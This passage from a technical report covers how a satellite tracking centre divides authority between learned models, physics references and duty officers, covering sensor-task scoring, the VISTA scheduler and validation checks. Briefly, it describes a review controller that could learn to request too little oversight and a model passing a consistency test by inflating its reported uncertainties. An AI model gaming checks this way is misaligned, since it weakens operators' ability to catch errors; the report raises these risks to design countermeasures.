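GURU's actual procedures maintain this difference, because people set the constraints and approve avoidance manoeuvres. But if a specification used the wording "physics decides", an officer who wasted fuel could blame the propagator. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so a propagator cannot be part of it. The centre's documents should therefore reserve "decides" for people, and say that a reference confirms or rejects a prediction and that a runtime check allows or blocks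 an action.

With those terms, a first version of the centre's division of authority might look like this:

| Decision | Learned model | Independent reference or check | Person | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which satellite a point of light belongs to | Proposes a match | Rejects matches that do not fit the predicted path | An analyst resolves disputed matches | The detection stays unassigned |
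| Which satellite to observe next | Ranks A, B and C | Blocks commands outside the telescope's limits | The duty officer chooses | The telescope follows the schedule she approved earlier |
| Whether a close approach needs attention | Flags the pair of satellites | Calculates the distance and the probability of collision | The duty officer orders another look or alerts the commander | The alert goes to a second officer |
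| Whether to move the friendly satellite | None | Confirms that a manoeuvre is possible and creates no new close approach | The commander decides | The satellite keeps its course and the alert goes to the deputy |
| Whether to install a new model or change a limit | None | Repeats the earlier tests | A named senior officer signs | The present version stays in use |

The last column matters because doing nothing can also be dangerous. A satellite that keeps its course may be hit, so an unanswered alert has to reach somebody else.

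### Letting confidence reduce human review

The centre's table assigns the same checks to every case, which takes a lot of work when there are thousands. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, an Army War College paper by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff hosted by West Point, proposes varying the amount of human review from one target to the next. It deals with ground targets, where software scanning satellite images could produce thousands of candidates faster than analysts could inspect them.

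The controller takes in the model's confidence that it has found a target and the commander's risk tolerance, which the commander sets with a dial. Both range from 0 to 100. The controller classes each input as low, moderate or high, and the classes overlap. A risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high. Together, these inputs partly match four combinations of classes, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

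Written rules assign each combination a level of review: 0 for minimum, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum. If the four rules that apply to a target give 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 1, their average is 0.5. The target gets moderate review because its average is between 0.25 and 0.75, inclusive.

Under maximum review, a person checks the output of each step before the next one starts. Under moderate review, a person steps in only when the model's confidence or the estimated risk of unintended harm does not meet a strict threshold. Under minimum review, software completes every step before the final authorisation, which is always a person's decision.

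The proposal usefully directs scarce attention to doubtful cases and lets the commander explicitly express a judgement that physics can't supply. A commander might accept little risk with civilians nearby, but much more when friendly troops are about to be overrun. A dial also makes that choice easy to record and review.

Its weakness is that it uses confidence to reduce review. With the dial set high, a model that mistakes B for A at 95 per cent confidence triggers less review than one that makes the same mistake at 50 per cent. Lowrance and colleagues recognise that classifiers make mistakes on inputs unlike their training data, such as partly hidden targets in winter after training on exposed targets in summer. They also accept that an object the model misses has no score, and recommend that analysts spot-check the images. The final authorisation helps less than it might, because the officer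 who gives it may be working from unverified information.

Lowrance and colleagues leave testing the controller to future work. They suggest that a later version could learn how much review to request, with a penalty whenever a person has to correct it. Such a controller could learn to request too little review, because few people would then be looking and undetected mistakes would bring no penalty.

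The tracking centre could keep the useful part of the adjustment by adding human review when confidence is low, but never removing the independent check when confidence is high. The commander's dial could then control how many routine observations go ahead without individual approval, but only for satellites whose identity a separate measurement has recently confirmed.

### Transferring authority in stages

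A division of authority that suits the first month of operation may be too strict after a year of good results. *On-Orbit Space AI* (Wang, 2026), a survey of AI for groups of satellites, describes how operators commonly introduce autonomy in stages. They first test the software in simulation and, where possible, on real hardware, and then run it in an advisory mode. Next they let it act while people watch, and finally they give it more autonomy within defined limits. Even then, many missions need people to inspect, approve or veto safety-relevant actions, especially manoeuvres.

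Model updates need similar care. Wang recommends sending a new version to a few pilot satellites first, monitoring the results and returning automatically to a known safe version if performance falls. Wang expects many learned functions to remain advisory until operators routinely manage updates this way, and sees the main obstacle to deployment as a lack of defensible evidence that operators will detect and contain unsafe behaviour, rather than a lack of capability.

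Introducing autonomy in stages lets operators find faults while people can still stop those faults from having any effect. But the survey summarises other research and does not compare staged introduction with any alternative. It also concerns satellites, which may have to act before anyone can approve when they are out of contact with the ground, whereas an officer at the tracking centre's telescope console usually has time to answer. The centre therefore needs its own reason for going beyond advisory use, such as a measured loss of observations while recommendations wait for approval.

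A good record in advisory mode is weaker evidence than it looks. When an officer rejects a recommendation, nobody learns what it would have led to. Approvals count for little if officers gave them without checking. The record also covers only one version of the model. If the supplier retrains the model, the new version may fail on nights that the old one handled well.

For these reasons the centre should transfer authority to the software one function at a time, and record what evidence each transfer needs, which officer approves it and which events reverse it. It might begin by letting the software schedule repeat observations of satellites that have not manoeuvred for a month, with the duty officer able to cancel them. If the centre then lost custody of one of those satellites, or the supplier installed a new model, scheduling would return to advisory mode until the named officer approved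 the transfer again.

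## Build the ranking of sensor tasks

At the tracking centre, the learned model may rank satellites A, B and C, but the duty officer chooses which one the telescope observes. To choose well, she needs to know what the ranking measures and what it leaves out. Part of a ranking depends on physical factors, such as how uncertain each track is. The rest depends on a judgement about which satellites matter, which can be built into a scoring formula without anyone noticing.

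### The scheduling problem

A scheduler weighs J, the uncertainty left in the catalogue, against U, the cost of using the sensors. In the full problem that Leiva-Vélez and colleagues set out, with N objects and M sensors, a table of admissible pairs limits its choices: m(j, i) is 1 if sensor j can observe object i at that moment and 0 if it cannot. The scheduler also has to look ahead over a horizon of H steps, such as the observing slots in one night, while the covariance of every unobserved object grows. It tries to minimise the expected value of this total:

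Σ [ J(catalogue after step k) + λ U(assignments at step k) ], for k = 1 to H

The centre's one telescope has four options in each of a night's 12 slots, which gives 4¹², or about 17 million, possible sequences. That count includes some sequences that point the telescope below the horizon. A common shortcut is to score each possible look separately and choose the best one.

### What one look is worth

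One way to score a look is by its expected information gain, which is how much it should reduce the uncertainty in a track. For a single position coordinate, the score follows from the Kalman update. Let P be the variance of the predicted position and R the variance of the measurement error. After a successful measurement, the variance is

P_new = P − P²/(P + R) = PR/(P + R)

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a bell-shaped error distribution is ½ ln(2πe × variance). The gain is the entropy before the look minus the entropy after it:

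½ ln(P / P_new) = ½ ln(1 + P/R)

The telescope may also fail to detect the satellite. If it succeeds with probability p, and a missed detection teaches the centre nothing, then

expected gain = p × ½ ln(1 + P/R)

Scores are measured in nats. Halving the error in a track gains ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. With a measurement error of 0.5 kilometres, R is 0.25, and the three satellites score as follows.

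| Satellite | Predicted error | P/R | Gain if detected | Chance of detection | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 km | 16 | 1.42 | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| B | 0.5 km | 1 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| C | 5 km | 100 | 2.31 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

A ranks first. The centre would learn the most from a successful look at C, but C is faint and the telescope will probably miss it. B is easy to see but already well known.

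*Unified Orbit-Attitude Estimation and Sensor Tasking Framework* (Paul and Fan, 2026) applies the same measure of gain to the full covariance of position and velocity, replacing the two variances with the determinants of the covariance matrices before and after the look. The formula implies that the gain grows with the initial uncertainty, and *Information-Based Trajectory Planning for Spacecraft-to-Spacecraft Tracking and Navigation in Cislunar Space* (2026) found this in simulations of one spacecraft tracking another.

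The score gives missed detections no value, a convenient assumption that is not quite true. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that A has left its predicted path. If the telescope looks for A and finds nothing, that chance rises to about 34 per cent, because the telescope would detect A nine times out of ten if it were on that path. For C, with the same starting chance, a blank image raises it only to 8 per cent. The centre should therefore keep its blank images and use them to question tracks.

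### Priorities have to come from command

The formula gives a nat of information about A the same weight as a nat about C. If C may be manoeuvring towards a friendly satellite, the commander may well consider information about C more important. Suppose the software multiplies each score by the satellite's priority, and the commander doubles C's priority. C's score rises from 0.92 to 1.85, which puts it ahead of A with no change in the physics. C overtakes A once its priority is about 1.4 times A's, so a modest difference of opinion about the two satellites is enough to reverse the ranking.

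The choice of formula can also reverse the ranking. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues also use a score that they call expected information gain, but theirs is the predicted reduction in error in kilometres. In the single-coordinate example, a successful look would cut A's error by about 1.5 kilometres and C's by about 4.5. Multiplying these reductions by the chances of detection gives 1.36 for A and 1.80 for C, so C comes first even though the priorities haven't changed. The order differs because the logarithmic score depends on the proportional reduction in error, while the score in kilometres favours the satellites with the largest errors.

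Either formula can be reasonable, depending on the centre's goal. If the centre wants to avoid losing any satellite, large errors may matter most. If it wants to predict close approaches, reducing A's error from 2 kilometres to 0.5 may be more useful than making a doubtful attempt on C. The programme should ask the commander to choose, using worked examples like this one, because an engineer who chooses alone is setting the commander's priorities.

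### When the best next look makes a poor plan

Suppose the centre has two slots tonight instead of one, and C sets below the horizon after the first. A scheduler that picks the best single observation each time starts with A. In the second slot it observes B if it has found A, or tries A again if not. The expected total is about 1.7 nats. Observing C first and A second gives about 2.2, ignoring the small growth in the errors between slots. The one-step ranking does worse because it doesn't account for C being unobservable in the second slot.

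One-step scoring can also keep a sensor on familiar objects. *Information-Driven Search and Track of Novel Space Objects* (2024) compared an information-driven sensor with a simple scan of the sky in 100 simulated trials. The information-driven sensor built a more accurate picture, partly because it followed up objects it had already detected. But it tended to stay on those objects or return to them, which is a drawback if the centre most needs to find new ones.

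Paul and Fan show why engineers accept such limits. Their scheduler directs satellites that watch cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon. With 26 sensors and 175 objects, there are about 10⁵⁷ ways to assign each sensor a different object in a single step. Planning several steps ahead would multiply that number, so they plan one step at a time. Even then, the software tests at most 5,000 assignments and keeps the best.

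In their simulations this worked well for position and velocity. The estimates stayed satisfactory as the number of objects rose to 202, and degraded only modestly when the time between scheduling decisions grew from 30 minutes to four hours. Estimates of which way each object was facing were much worse, and more of them diverged as the objects came to outnumber the sensors. Paul and Fan attribute this mainly to the difficulty of inferring an object's orientation from a distant point of light. They also note that their score leaves orientation out, so the scheduler could collect that information only by accident. They did not test a multi-step planner, so their results do not show how much planning further ahead would have helped.

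A scheduler can also add up the scores over the whole period and search for the best complete plan. *Concurrent Space-Based Observer Placement and Scheduling for Cislunar Space Domain Awareness* (2026) takes this approach with a different information score, summed over every time step, observer and target. Such a plan can reserve the first slot for C. This requires a large search, which the software may have to repeat whenever a satellite manoeuvres or clouds arrive.

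### How VISTA learns a schedule

With reinforcement learning, most of the computation happens before the system goes into service. Training adjusts the policy, the rule for choosing actions, to increase the sum of present and future rewards, so the policy can choose an action whose reward comes later over one with an immediate reward. In operation, the policy needs only a quick calculation for each decision.

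VISTA, the scheduler that Leiva-Vélez and colleagues published in September 2026, gives each sensor its own copy of one shared policy. A decision takes four steps:

1. The software removes every object that the sensor cannot observe.
2. It ranks the rest by uncertainty and by time since the last observation, and keeps a shortlist, which has 60 places in the large tests.
3. A neural network compares the shortlisted objects with one another, with the sensor's position and with what the other sensors are doing. A memory carries information forward from earlier decisions.
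4. The network scores each object on the shortlist, plus the option of staying put, and the policy chooses from those scores.

The shortlist lets the same network handle catalogues of very different sizes. Earlier learned schedulers typically gave every satellite a fixed place in the network's input and output, so a change in the catalogue could require retraining the network.

Leiva-Vélez and colleagues compared VISTA with random choice, observing the object that had waited longest, observing the most uncertain object, and the one-step score in kilometres. They also tested a simplified three-step search and an older type of recurrent network. The table gives VISTA's main results against the older network and the one-step score, which was the strongest classical method. Uncertainty here is the sum of an object's position errors in three directions, averaged over the catalogue.

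| Simulated test | VISTA | One-step score | Older network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sensor, 30 objects: time to reach an average of 1 km | 3.7 hours | 5.2 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 12 sensors, 2,000 objects: average after five hours | 0.08 km | 3.4 km | 12.6 km |
| 12 sensors, 5,000 objects, without retraining: average after five hours | 0.8 km | 29.9 km | 27.7 km |

The policy also worked with 20,000 objects, but it needed 48 sensors to bring the average down to 1 kilometre within five hours; 42 were not enough. Changing the orbits had a much worse effect. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues trained the single-sensor policy on orbits tilted between 35 and 85 degrees from the equator, then tested it on a band centred on 150 degrees, where satellites travel against the Earth's rotation. It finished with 68.8 per cent more uncertainty than the one-step score did. They suggest training on a wider range of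 orbits.

The large margins come from a simulator that gives the scheduler the true paths. The 12-sensor tests also treat every permitted observation as equally good, so in the centre's case C would be as easy to measure as A. The three-step search did no better than the one-step score, but Leiva-Vélez and colleagues acknowledge that they heavily simplified the search, so VISTA's advantage over a full multi-step planner is unknown.

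It is also unclear how far ahead VISTA plans. In training, rewards were discounted by a factor of 0.67 for each five-second step into the future, so a reward one minute away counted for less than 1 per cent of its value. The policy therefore probably learned more about moving efficiently between nearby objects and sharing work among sensors than about saving an observation for later in the night. A centre with slots of several minutes would have to train its own version and check that it handles cases like C's setting.

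Designing the reward again requires deciding what matters. When Leiva-Vélez and colleagues rewarded low average uncertainty in tests with few objects and fixed ground sensors, the policy neglected the most uncertain objects. To correct this, they added reward terms for the worst-tracked objects. Average uncertainty can stay low even when the sensors lose track of one satellite, which may be the one the commander needs most.

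Mission priority had no effect in any of these experiments. The shortlist formula includes a term for it, but the term's weight was zero, and the paper does not list priority among the network's inputs. In that version, doubling C's priority would not change the ranking. A buyer should require priority as an input and ask the supplier to vary it during training so that the policy learns to respond to it.

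### Looks that separate rival explanations

All of these schedulers rely on a correct covariance. After the mix-up with B, A's calculated error would be about 0.49 kilometres, and its expected gain would fall from 1.27 to 0.30, below even B's.

An analyst who sees A behaving oddly needs an observation that can distinguish between the possible causes. *Hypothesis-Driven Sensor Tasking for Space Domain Awareness* (Dagan, Becker and Sunberg, 2025) proposes a scheduler for choosing one. The analyst writes down the rival explanations, each with its own model of how the satellite would move. For example, unfolded solar panels would increase drag. The software runs a separate filter for each explanation. After every observation, it multiplies each explanation's probability by how well that explanation predicted the measurement, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one.

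To choose the next look, the software simulates possible observations and their results several steps ahead. It weighs two goals, keeping to the existing schedule and finding the right explanation:

reward = (1 − w) × schedule reward + w × explanation reward

In the tests, the schedule reward fell by 1 for every extra look at the suspect satellite. Dagan and colleagues tried two versions of the explanation reward. The first, the usual one, rewards any reduction in uncertainty about the explanations. The second is given once, when the software commits to an explanation before a deadline, and equals the probability the software then assigns to that explanation.

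The simulation covered five satellites in low orbit over an hour, with 40 minutes to explain an anomaly in one of them. When there were three possible explanations to distinguish, the commitment reward led to an average of 6.8 changes to the original schedule, compared with 26 for the usual reward. The usual reward also led to continued requests for observations after the deadline, when the answer no longer mattered.

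A harder test had four possible explanations: nothing unusual, new solar panels, an engine misfire and a loss of mass. At w = 0.94 the software took about one extra look and picked the right explanation 55 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. At w = 0.98 it took 8.6 looks and was right 65 per cent of the time. Those looks took sensor time away from the other satellites. With 150 simulated runs, chance could account for part of the ten-point gain.

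At the lower setting, the one look usually came early, when the competing orbits were still almost identical. The tracking centre could also waste a look by taking it too early. Suppose two possible explanations are that A fired its thruster and that it didn't, and their predicted positions are 0.2 kilometres apart. With a measurement error of 0.5 kilometres, a result exactly at the first predicted position favours that explanation by odds of only 1.08 to 1. If the centre waits until the predictions are 1.5 kilometres apart, an exact match gives odds of 90 to 1, assuming that the predictions themselves are precise.

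Operators would find w awkward to use as the "tuning knob" that Dagan and colleagues describe. In the test with three explanations, any setting below 0.92 left the original schedule unchanged. A setting of 0.94 worked well with three explanations but much less well with four. Operators would find it easier to choose between "one extra look, right about half the time" and "nine extra looks, right about two times in three", and let the software find the value of w.

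The list of explanations also included the right one in every test. At the centre, the list has to include "the light came from B", with a filter that assigns the disputed measurement to B. Otherwise the software can only divide the probability among wrong explanations.

### What the duty officer should see

Some early evidence about the display comes from interviews with future users of MACHINA, a Space Force system that turns operators' objectives into schedules for a worldwide network of telescopes. For *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024) interviewed members of a detachment of the 18th Space Defense Squadron, an operator of the GEODSS telescopes and people who test MACHINA. The paper's text gives the number of interviewees as eight, but its table lists seven. The researchers drew 22 requirements from the interviews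 and published some of them.

The interviewees wanted to know where a schedule came from and which objectives shaped it. One asked for a preview button that would play a tentative schedule forward, because the reasons for many failed observations were not obvious to users. Another wanted to set the priorities personally: "I don't want MACHINA generating priority itself". People may know about political events or a change in the commander's intent that are not reflected in the software's data. One operator stressed that a person should give final approval before a schedule runs. One interviewee said the centre's existing system "would be fooled if two objects changed places during an observation gap".

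This is good evidence of what a few experienced people wanted while the system was still in development. Nobody tested whether the features they asked for lead to better choices. The requests do fit the arithmetic, though, because the ranking of A, B and C depends on priorities and on estimates that an officer may have reason to doubt. The centre's screen could show her this:

| On the screen | A | B | C |
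|---|---|---|---|
| Score at present priorities | 1.27 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Main reason | 2 km error, easy to detect | Already well known | 5 km error, faint |
| Likely range of the score | 1.13 to 1.35 | 0.31 to 0.34 | 0.69 to 1.38 |
| Forecast error tomorrow if not observed tonight | 3 km | 0.8 km | 9 km |
| Change that would put it first | Already first | Priority raised 3.9 times | Priority raised 1.4 times |

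The forecast errors are illustrative, and the ranges assume a chance of detection of 0.80 to 0.95 for A, 0.90 to 0.98 for B and 0.30 to 0.60 for C. The ranges for A and C overlap, so a screen that showed only "Recommended: observe A" would hide how close the choice is. If the officer knows that the sky around C is unusually clear tonight, she has a good reason to choose C. Offering several options also matches an aim of the US military's wider work on decision software. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, which covers an experiment in May 2026, describes the goal of giving commanders a "menu of decisions".

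The forecast error shows what the officer loses by leaving a satellite unobserved, but a time may be easier to act on than a distance. *Decisive Mission Analysis Capability* (Harris, Cabello and colleagues, 2025), a paper on testing systems like MACHINA, uses a measure called shelf life, which is how long it takes for an object's predicted direction to be half a degree off. At that point a typical telescope may miss the object. Harris and colleagues expect a stable orbit estimate to last at least 24 hours. Their calculation needs the object's true path, which only a simulator can supply, so the centre would have to estimate shelf life from the covariance. The screen could then show that C will probably be findable until 3 a.m. tomorrow. All of these numbers depend on the track being right, so the independent physics check that Grosvenor and colleagues require still has to confirm the predictions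 behind them.

Scores are easy to explain when they come from a formula but hard when they come from a learned policy. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues measured which features were associated with the network's attention, the weight it gives to each object. In the single-sensor tests these were mainly uncertainty and time since the last observation. The researchers warn that such associations do not establish cause, so presenting these features to the officer as reasons would overstate the evidence. The centre could show the formula's score beside the policy's ranking, label it as a comparison and highlight any disagreement. It could also let the officer change one input and run the ranking again. If halving C's error does not change C's rank, its uncertainty probably did not determine that rank.

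Four interviewees from the squadron's detachment sketched a timeline that could scroll back to past observations, with successes in green and misses in red, and forward to planned ones. They wanted to choose which missed observations should raise an alert, since most misses are routine and can wait. Clicking on a satellite would show the telescope assigned to it, the local time and weather there, and the satellite's usual behaviour. Separate tests with people would need to establish whether officers weigh any of this information or simply accept the top line of the ranking.

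The software should let the officer enter a new priority, see the ranking before and after, and confirm the change before it affects the telescope. It should record who made the change and why. It should also give the change an expiry time, because otherwise C's doubled priority could still be taking slots from A weeks after the reason for it had passed.

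## Confirm the model's output against a validated reference

The duty officer's ranking depends on accurate tracks, and the learned model's confidence in its tracks is weak evidence that they are right. The tracking centre therefore needs a validated reference, a model or algorithm that is independent of the learned model and has proven accuracy for a stated use and range of conditions. Comparing the two can catch errors, but only if the reference is as accurate as its developers claim and does not make the same mistakes as the learned model.

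### What makes a reference validated

The Pentagon's main rule on validating models is Instruction 5000.61, the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024). The Department of Defense (2026) still cited it in an information sheet issued in January. Under the instruction, verification establishes that software matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation measures how accurately the software represents the real world for a particular use. Accreditation is an official decision that the software is acceptable for that use.

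If the centre's propagator and the developer's specification both left out air drag, the software would pass verification but could still fail validation for low orbits, where drag noticeably changes a satellite's path. Accreditation also covers only a specific use, so an authority that accredits the propagator for pointing telescopes has not accredited it for predicting collisions, which requires much smaller errors.

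The instruction covers models that support the department's decisions and defines a model as any physical, mathematical or logical representation of a system or process. On a plain reading that includes the learned tracker, so the centre would need accreditation for both the tracker and the reference. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a model represents foreign forces accurately, so the centre should expect to involve it if the propagator includes assumptions about how a foreign military satellite manoeuvres. An Air Force programme must also follow the U.S. Air Force's *Verification, Validation and Accreditation (VV&A)* (2020).

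The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.102, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), sets more detailed requirements. It covers models whose results replace live data in operational and live-fire tests, so it doesn't govern the centre's everyday use of a propagator, but its rules are worth copying. Validation plans must state the range of conditions they cover and list any influential conditions that the tests leave out. Nobody may validate a model with the data used to build, fit or train it. Where live data are missing, testers can sometimes extrapolate from physical laws if they understand the model's limits and quantify the uncertainty. In other cases, the missing data may prevent accreditation.

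A record for the centre's propagator might contain these entries, with illustrative numbers:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stated use | Confirming satellite positions predicted up to 24 hours ahead |
| Stated range | Near-circular orbits, last observation no more than two days old, no known manoeuvre since then |
| Comparison with real observations | Three months of radar measurements that the developers did not use to build or tune the software |
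| Known error after 24 hours | Standard deviations of 0.7 km along the orbit, 0.7 km sideways and 0.35 km vertically |
| Accreditation | Software version, known limitations, responsible authority and date of the decision |

Grosvenor and colleagues show how a developer can find the limits of such a range. They tested the orbital simulator behind some of GURU's training data on 1,626 real manoeuvres by 19 satellites. They simulated each manoeuvre and, in 607 cases, could compare the result with the satellite's observed orbit afterwards. For routine station-keeping and small adjustments in low orbit, the median error was 1.7 to 1.9 kilometres. The observed orbits had errors of around a kilometre, so the test could not have shown much better accuracy. About 33 per cent of manoeuvres with several thruster firings failed validation, compared with about 5 per cent of those with one. Some simulated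 positions were thousands of kilometres off.

A sensible stated range for this simulator would include small single firings in low orbit and exclude manoeuvres with several firings. Its accuracy is unknown for the roughly 60 per cent of manoeuvres that lacked suitable tracking data. Grosvenor and colleagues reasonably call this a limitation of the data rather than a deficiency of the model, but an accreditation authority would still have no evidence for those cases. The simulator also received the details of each real manoeuvre, so the test does not show that it could predict one.

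### Propagator, classical filter or new measurement

The centre can check the model's output for satellite A with a propagator, a classical filter or a new measurement. Each tests a different part of the model's work.

| Check | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Propagator | Whether A's predicted path follows from its starting state and the known forces | A wrong starting state or a thruster firing |
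| Classical filter | Whether the learned update of A's track fits the measurements | A measurement that came from B |
| New measurement | Whether A is where the model predicted | An error in distance, if a single telescope makes the measurement |

The propagator takes little compute and no telescope time, but it adds no new information about where A is. If the starting position is wrong by 3 kilometres, even an accurate propagator will carry the error forward.

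A classical filter computes its own state and covariance directly from the measurements. Two classical methods can also check each other. *Maneuver Detection via a Confidence Dominance Maneuver Indicator* (Zhou, Armellin and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Kelecy and Jah that compared an extended Kalman filter with batch least squares, which fits one orbit to a whole set of measurements. An unknown manoeuvre can lead the batch method to the wrong orbit, so a growing difference between the two results suggests that the satellite has manoeuvred.

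Only a new measurement provides fresh evidence about A, and it takes a telescope slot that B or C could have had. The measurement may also be incomplete. Zhou and colleagues note that an optical sensor gives two angles, while a radar usually gives a distance as well. If the model places A in the right direction but 5 kilometres too far away, one telescope image may not show the error. A second image, taken from another site or later in the pass, can reveal it because the viewing angle has changed.

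### Working the comparison

To compare the learned model with the propagator, the centre's software takes four steps:

1. It checks that the case lies within the reference's stated range. If A's last observation is three days old, the propagator cannot confirm the prediction, and the case goes straight to another look or an analyst.
2. It computes the model's prediction and the reference's prediction for the same moment, each with its covariance.
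3. It compares the difference between the two positions with the difference that their covariances would lead it to expect.
4. If the predictions agree, it accepts the model's prediction. If they disagree, it requests another look, provided that a sensor can observe A before the decision is due. Otherwise it refers the case to an analyst, along with both predictions.

The third step uses the square of the Mahalanobis distance, the measure that many trackers use for association:

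d² = (m − r)ᵀ C⁻¹ (m − r)

The model predicts position m, the reference predicts position r, and C is the covariance of their difference. If the two predictions have independent errors, C is the sum of their covariances. With errors of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.35 kilometres in each prediction, the standard deviations of the difference are about 1, 1 and 0.5 kilometres.

When both covariances are right and the errors are normally distributed, d² follows a chi-square distribution. In three dimensions, it exceeds 11.34 in 1 per cent of cases, so the centre can use 11.34 as its limit.

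| Case | Differences (km) | Standard deviations (km) | d² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate difference | 3, 1, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 9 + 1 + 1 = 11 | Passes |
| Larger difference along the orbit | 4, 1, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 16 + 1 + 1 = 18 | Fails |
| Same difference, doubled uncertainties | 4, 1, 0.5 | 2, 2, 1 | 4 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 4.5 | Passes |

The last case shows that a model can pass the test by reporting larger uncertainties. Doubling them divides d² by four without making the model any more accurate. A supplier could exploit this by tuning its model to report large covariances. The centre should therefore set a maximum uncertainty and treat any output above it as unconfirmed. It can also average d² over many ordinary cases. The average should be close to 3, one for each dimension, and a value near 1 would suggest that the reported uncertainties are too large.

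The table treats errors in the three directions as uncorrelated, but in real tracks they are often correlated. If the along-orbit and sideways errors have a correlation of 0.5, they tend to have the same sign, and the moderate difference scores 10.3 and still passes. If the correlation is −0.5, the same difference scores 18.3 and fails, because the model and the reference differ in the same direction on both axes, which is unlikely when the errors tend to have opposite signs. The software therefore needs the whole covariance matrix, not just a separate error bar for each direction.

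### The cost of false alarms

Even if the model and the reference both work as claimed, the test flags 1 per cent of good predictions. For a catalogue of 20,000 objects, this sends 200 good predictions to analysts in every cycle, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take more than 33 hours. If 50 other objects have bad tracks and the test catches 40 of them, only one flagged case in six would be a real problem, and analysts might start to dismiss the flags.

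Raising the limit to 16.27 would reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, or 20 cases per cycle, but it would also let more real errors through. For example, a difference of 3.7 kilometres along the orbit, with the other differences unchanged, gives a d² of 15.7 and would pass.

A second observation before referral can reduce the analysts' work without raising the limit. If the new measurement's errors are unrelated to whatever caused the first flag, a second test at the 1 per cent level would leave about two of the 200 false alarms. But this would take 200 observations, and the tracking centre has 12 slots a night. A centre that small should save its extra observations for cases that could affect a decision in the next day, such as whether to move the friendly satellite.

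The 1 per cent rate also depends on covariances that may be wrong. Zhou and colleagues note that hand-set thresholds are hard to tune and may not work well in new situations. Their method starts with a region that should contain the satellite's true starting state with a chosen probability. The software searches that region for the state that best explains the new measurement without a manoeuvre. It converts the remaining mismatch into a confidence level and reports a manoeuvre if that level exceeds the one chosen for the starting region. A second version combines the results over a range of starting levels, so nobody has to choose one.

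In simulated angles-only tracking between the Earth and the Moon, the second version identified manoeuvres with up to 99.33 per cent accuracy, at least 10 per cent higher than the competing methods. This is promising for cases with very few measurements, but it comes from simulation. Even if that accuracy carried over to a catalogue of 20,000 objects, the method would make about 134 mistakes per cycle.

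Zhou and colleagues halve the squared distance before comparing it with the chi-square value, so anyone who borrows the formulas should also check the scaling. Halving would reduce the failing score of 18 to 9, which is below the 11.34 limit, and the case would pass.

### When agreement or disagreement misleads

Suppose A fires its thruster overnight, but the propagator still predicts the old path. A change in speed of 0.1 metres per second along a near-circular orbit puts a satellite about 26 kilometres from its predicted position a day later. A learned model trained on similar adjustments that A makes every month might predict the new position correctly and still fail the test, because the reference was wrong.

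A failed comparison therefore shows only that the two predictions are incompatible. The software should keep both, rather than automatically replacing the model's answer with the propagator's, and request an observation at a time when the predicted positions clearly differ. If the telescope can't observe A in time, the analyst needs to know whether A has manoeuvred recently and whether its owner has announced anything.

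Agreement with a reference can also mislead, because a model trained on the reference's output may learn its errors. GURU's developers used the SGP4 propagator to convert public orbit data into positions and velocities, then trained the forecaster on the results. They also name SGP4 as one of the references that confirm GURU's satellite work. If SGP4 handles drag badly for some group of satellites, the forecaster may have learned the same distorted paths, and its agreement with SGP4 would be little evidence that either is right.

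Grosvenor and colleagues recognise the general danger of shared failures and cite a study of nuclear operating experience. The study's main concern about such failures is a software fault present in every identical copy, because one trigger could make all the copies fail together. Grosvenor and colleagues recommend checks that differ from the learned model in function and implementation. They also list high-fidelity propagation as a reference. It would be more independent of the forecaster if it started from better measurements. A buyer should ask which propagator generated the training data and require a different one, with different starting data, for confirmation.

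Sensors can cause shared errors too. If the telescope's clock is wrong by a tenth of a second, a satellite moving at 7.5 kilometres per second will appear about 0.75 kilometres from its true position in every measurement. The outputs of the learned model and the classical filter would both contain that error. The Department of Defense's test manual treats a constant error like this as systematic uncertainty, which more samples from the same source cannot reduce. A measurement from another site, with its own clock, could reveal it.

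Shared errors also distort the comparison. Suppose two predictions of one coordinate each have a standard deviation of 1 kilometre. If their errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.4 kilometres. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, it is only 0.45 kilometres. In that case, software that wrongly assumed independence would accept a difference of up to 3.6 kilometres at the 99 per cent level, when it should flag anything above about 1.2 kilometres. The comparison also cannot detect error that both predictions share, because subtracting one from the other removes it.

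The most serious case for the tracking centre is a bad track shared by both methods. After the software attributes B's light to A, the learned model and the propagator both start from the wrong position. Their predictions may agree almost perfectly, so d² is close to zero and the software confirms the model's wrong prediction.

Starting the reference from A's earlier track, before the disputed measurement, may not reveal the wrong match. A's predicted error was 2 kilometres and the telescope's measurement error was 0.5 kilometres, which gives a combined variance of 4.25 square kilometres. If B's light was 3 kilometres from A's predicted position, the squared difference divided by that variance is about 2.1. That is below the 99 per cent limit of 6.63 for one coordinate, so the wrong match would still pass the test.

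Observing A again after B has moved away is much more effective. The mistaken update moved A's estimate by 2.8 kilometres and reduced its stated error to about 0.49 kilometres. If the original prediction was right and the telescope now detects A there, the same calculation gives about 16, well above the limit. But if the software's association step discards the new detection as too far from A's track, the centre loses the evidence that the track is wrong.

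### What GURU's satellite experiments measured

Grosvenor and colleagues tested one learned part of their satellite system, a model that scores the risk of a close approach between two objects. They began with 3,898 reportable events from the public record and added generated examples that followed the same official criteria. GURU's encoder turned each object's orbital history into an embedding, or numerical summary. A small neural network used the two embeddings to predict whether the event would qualify for an emergency report.

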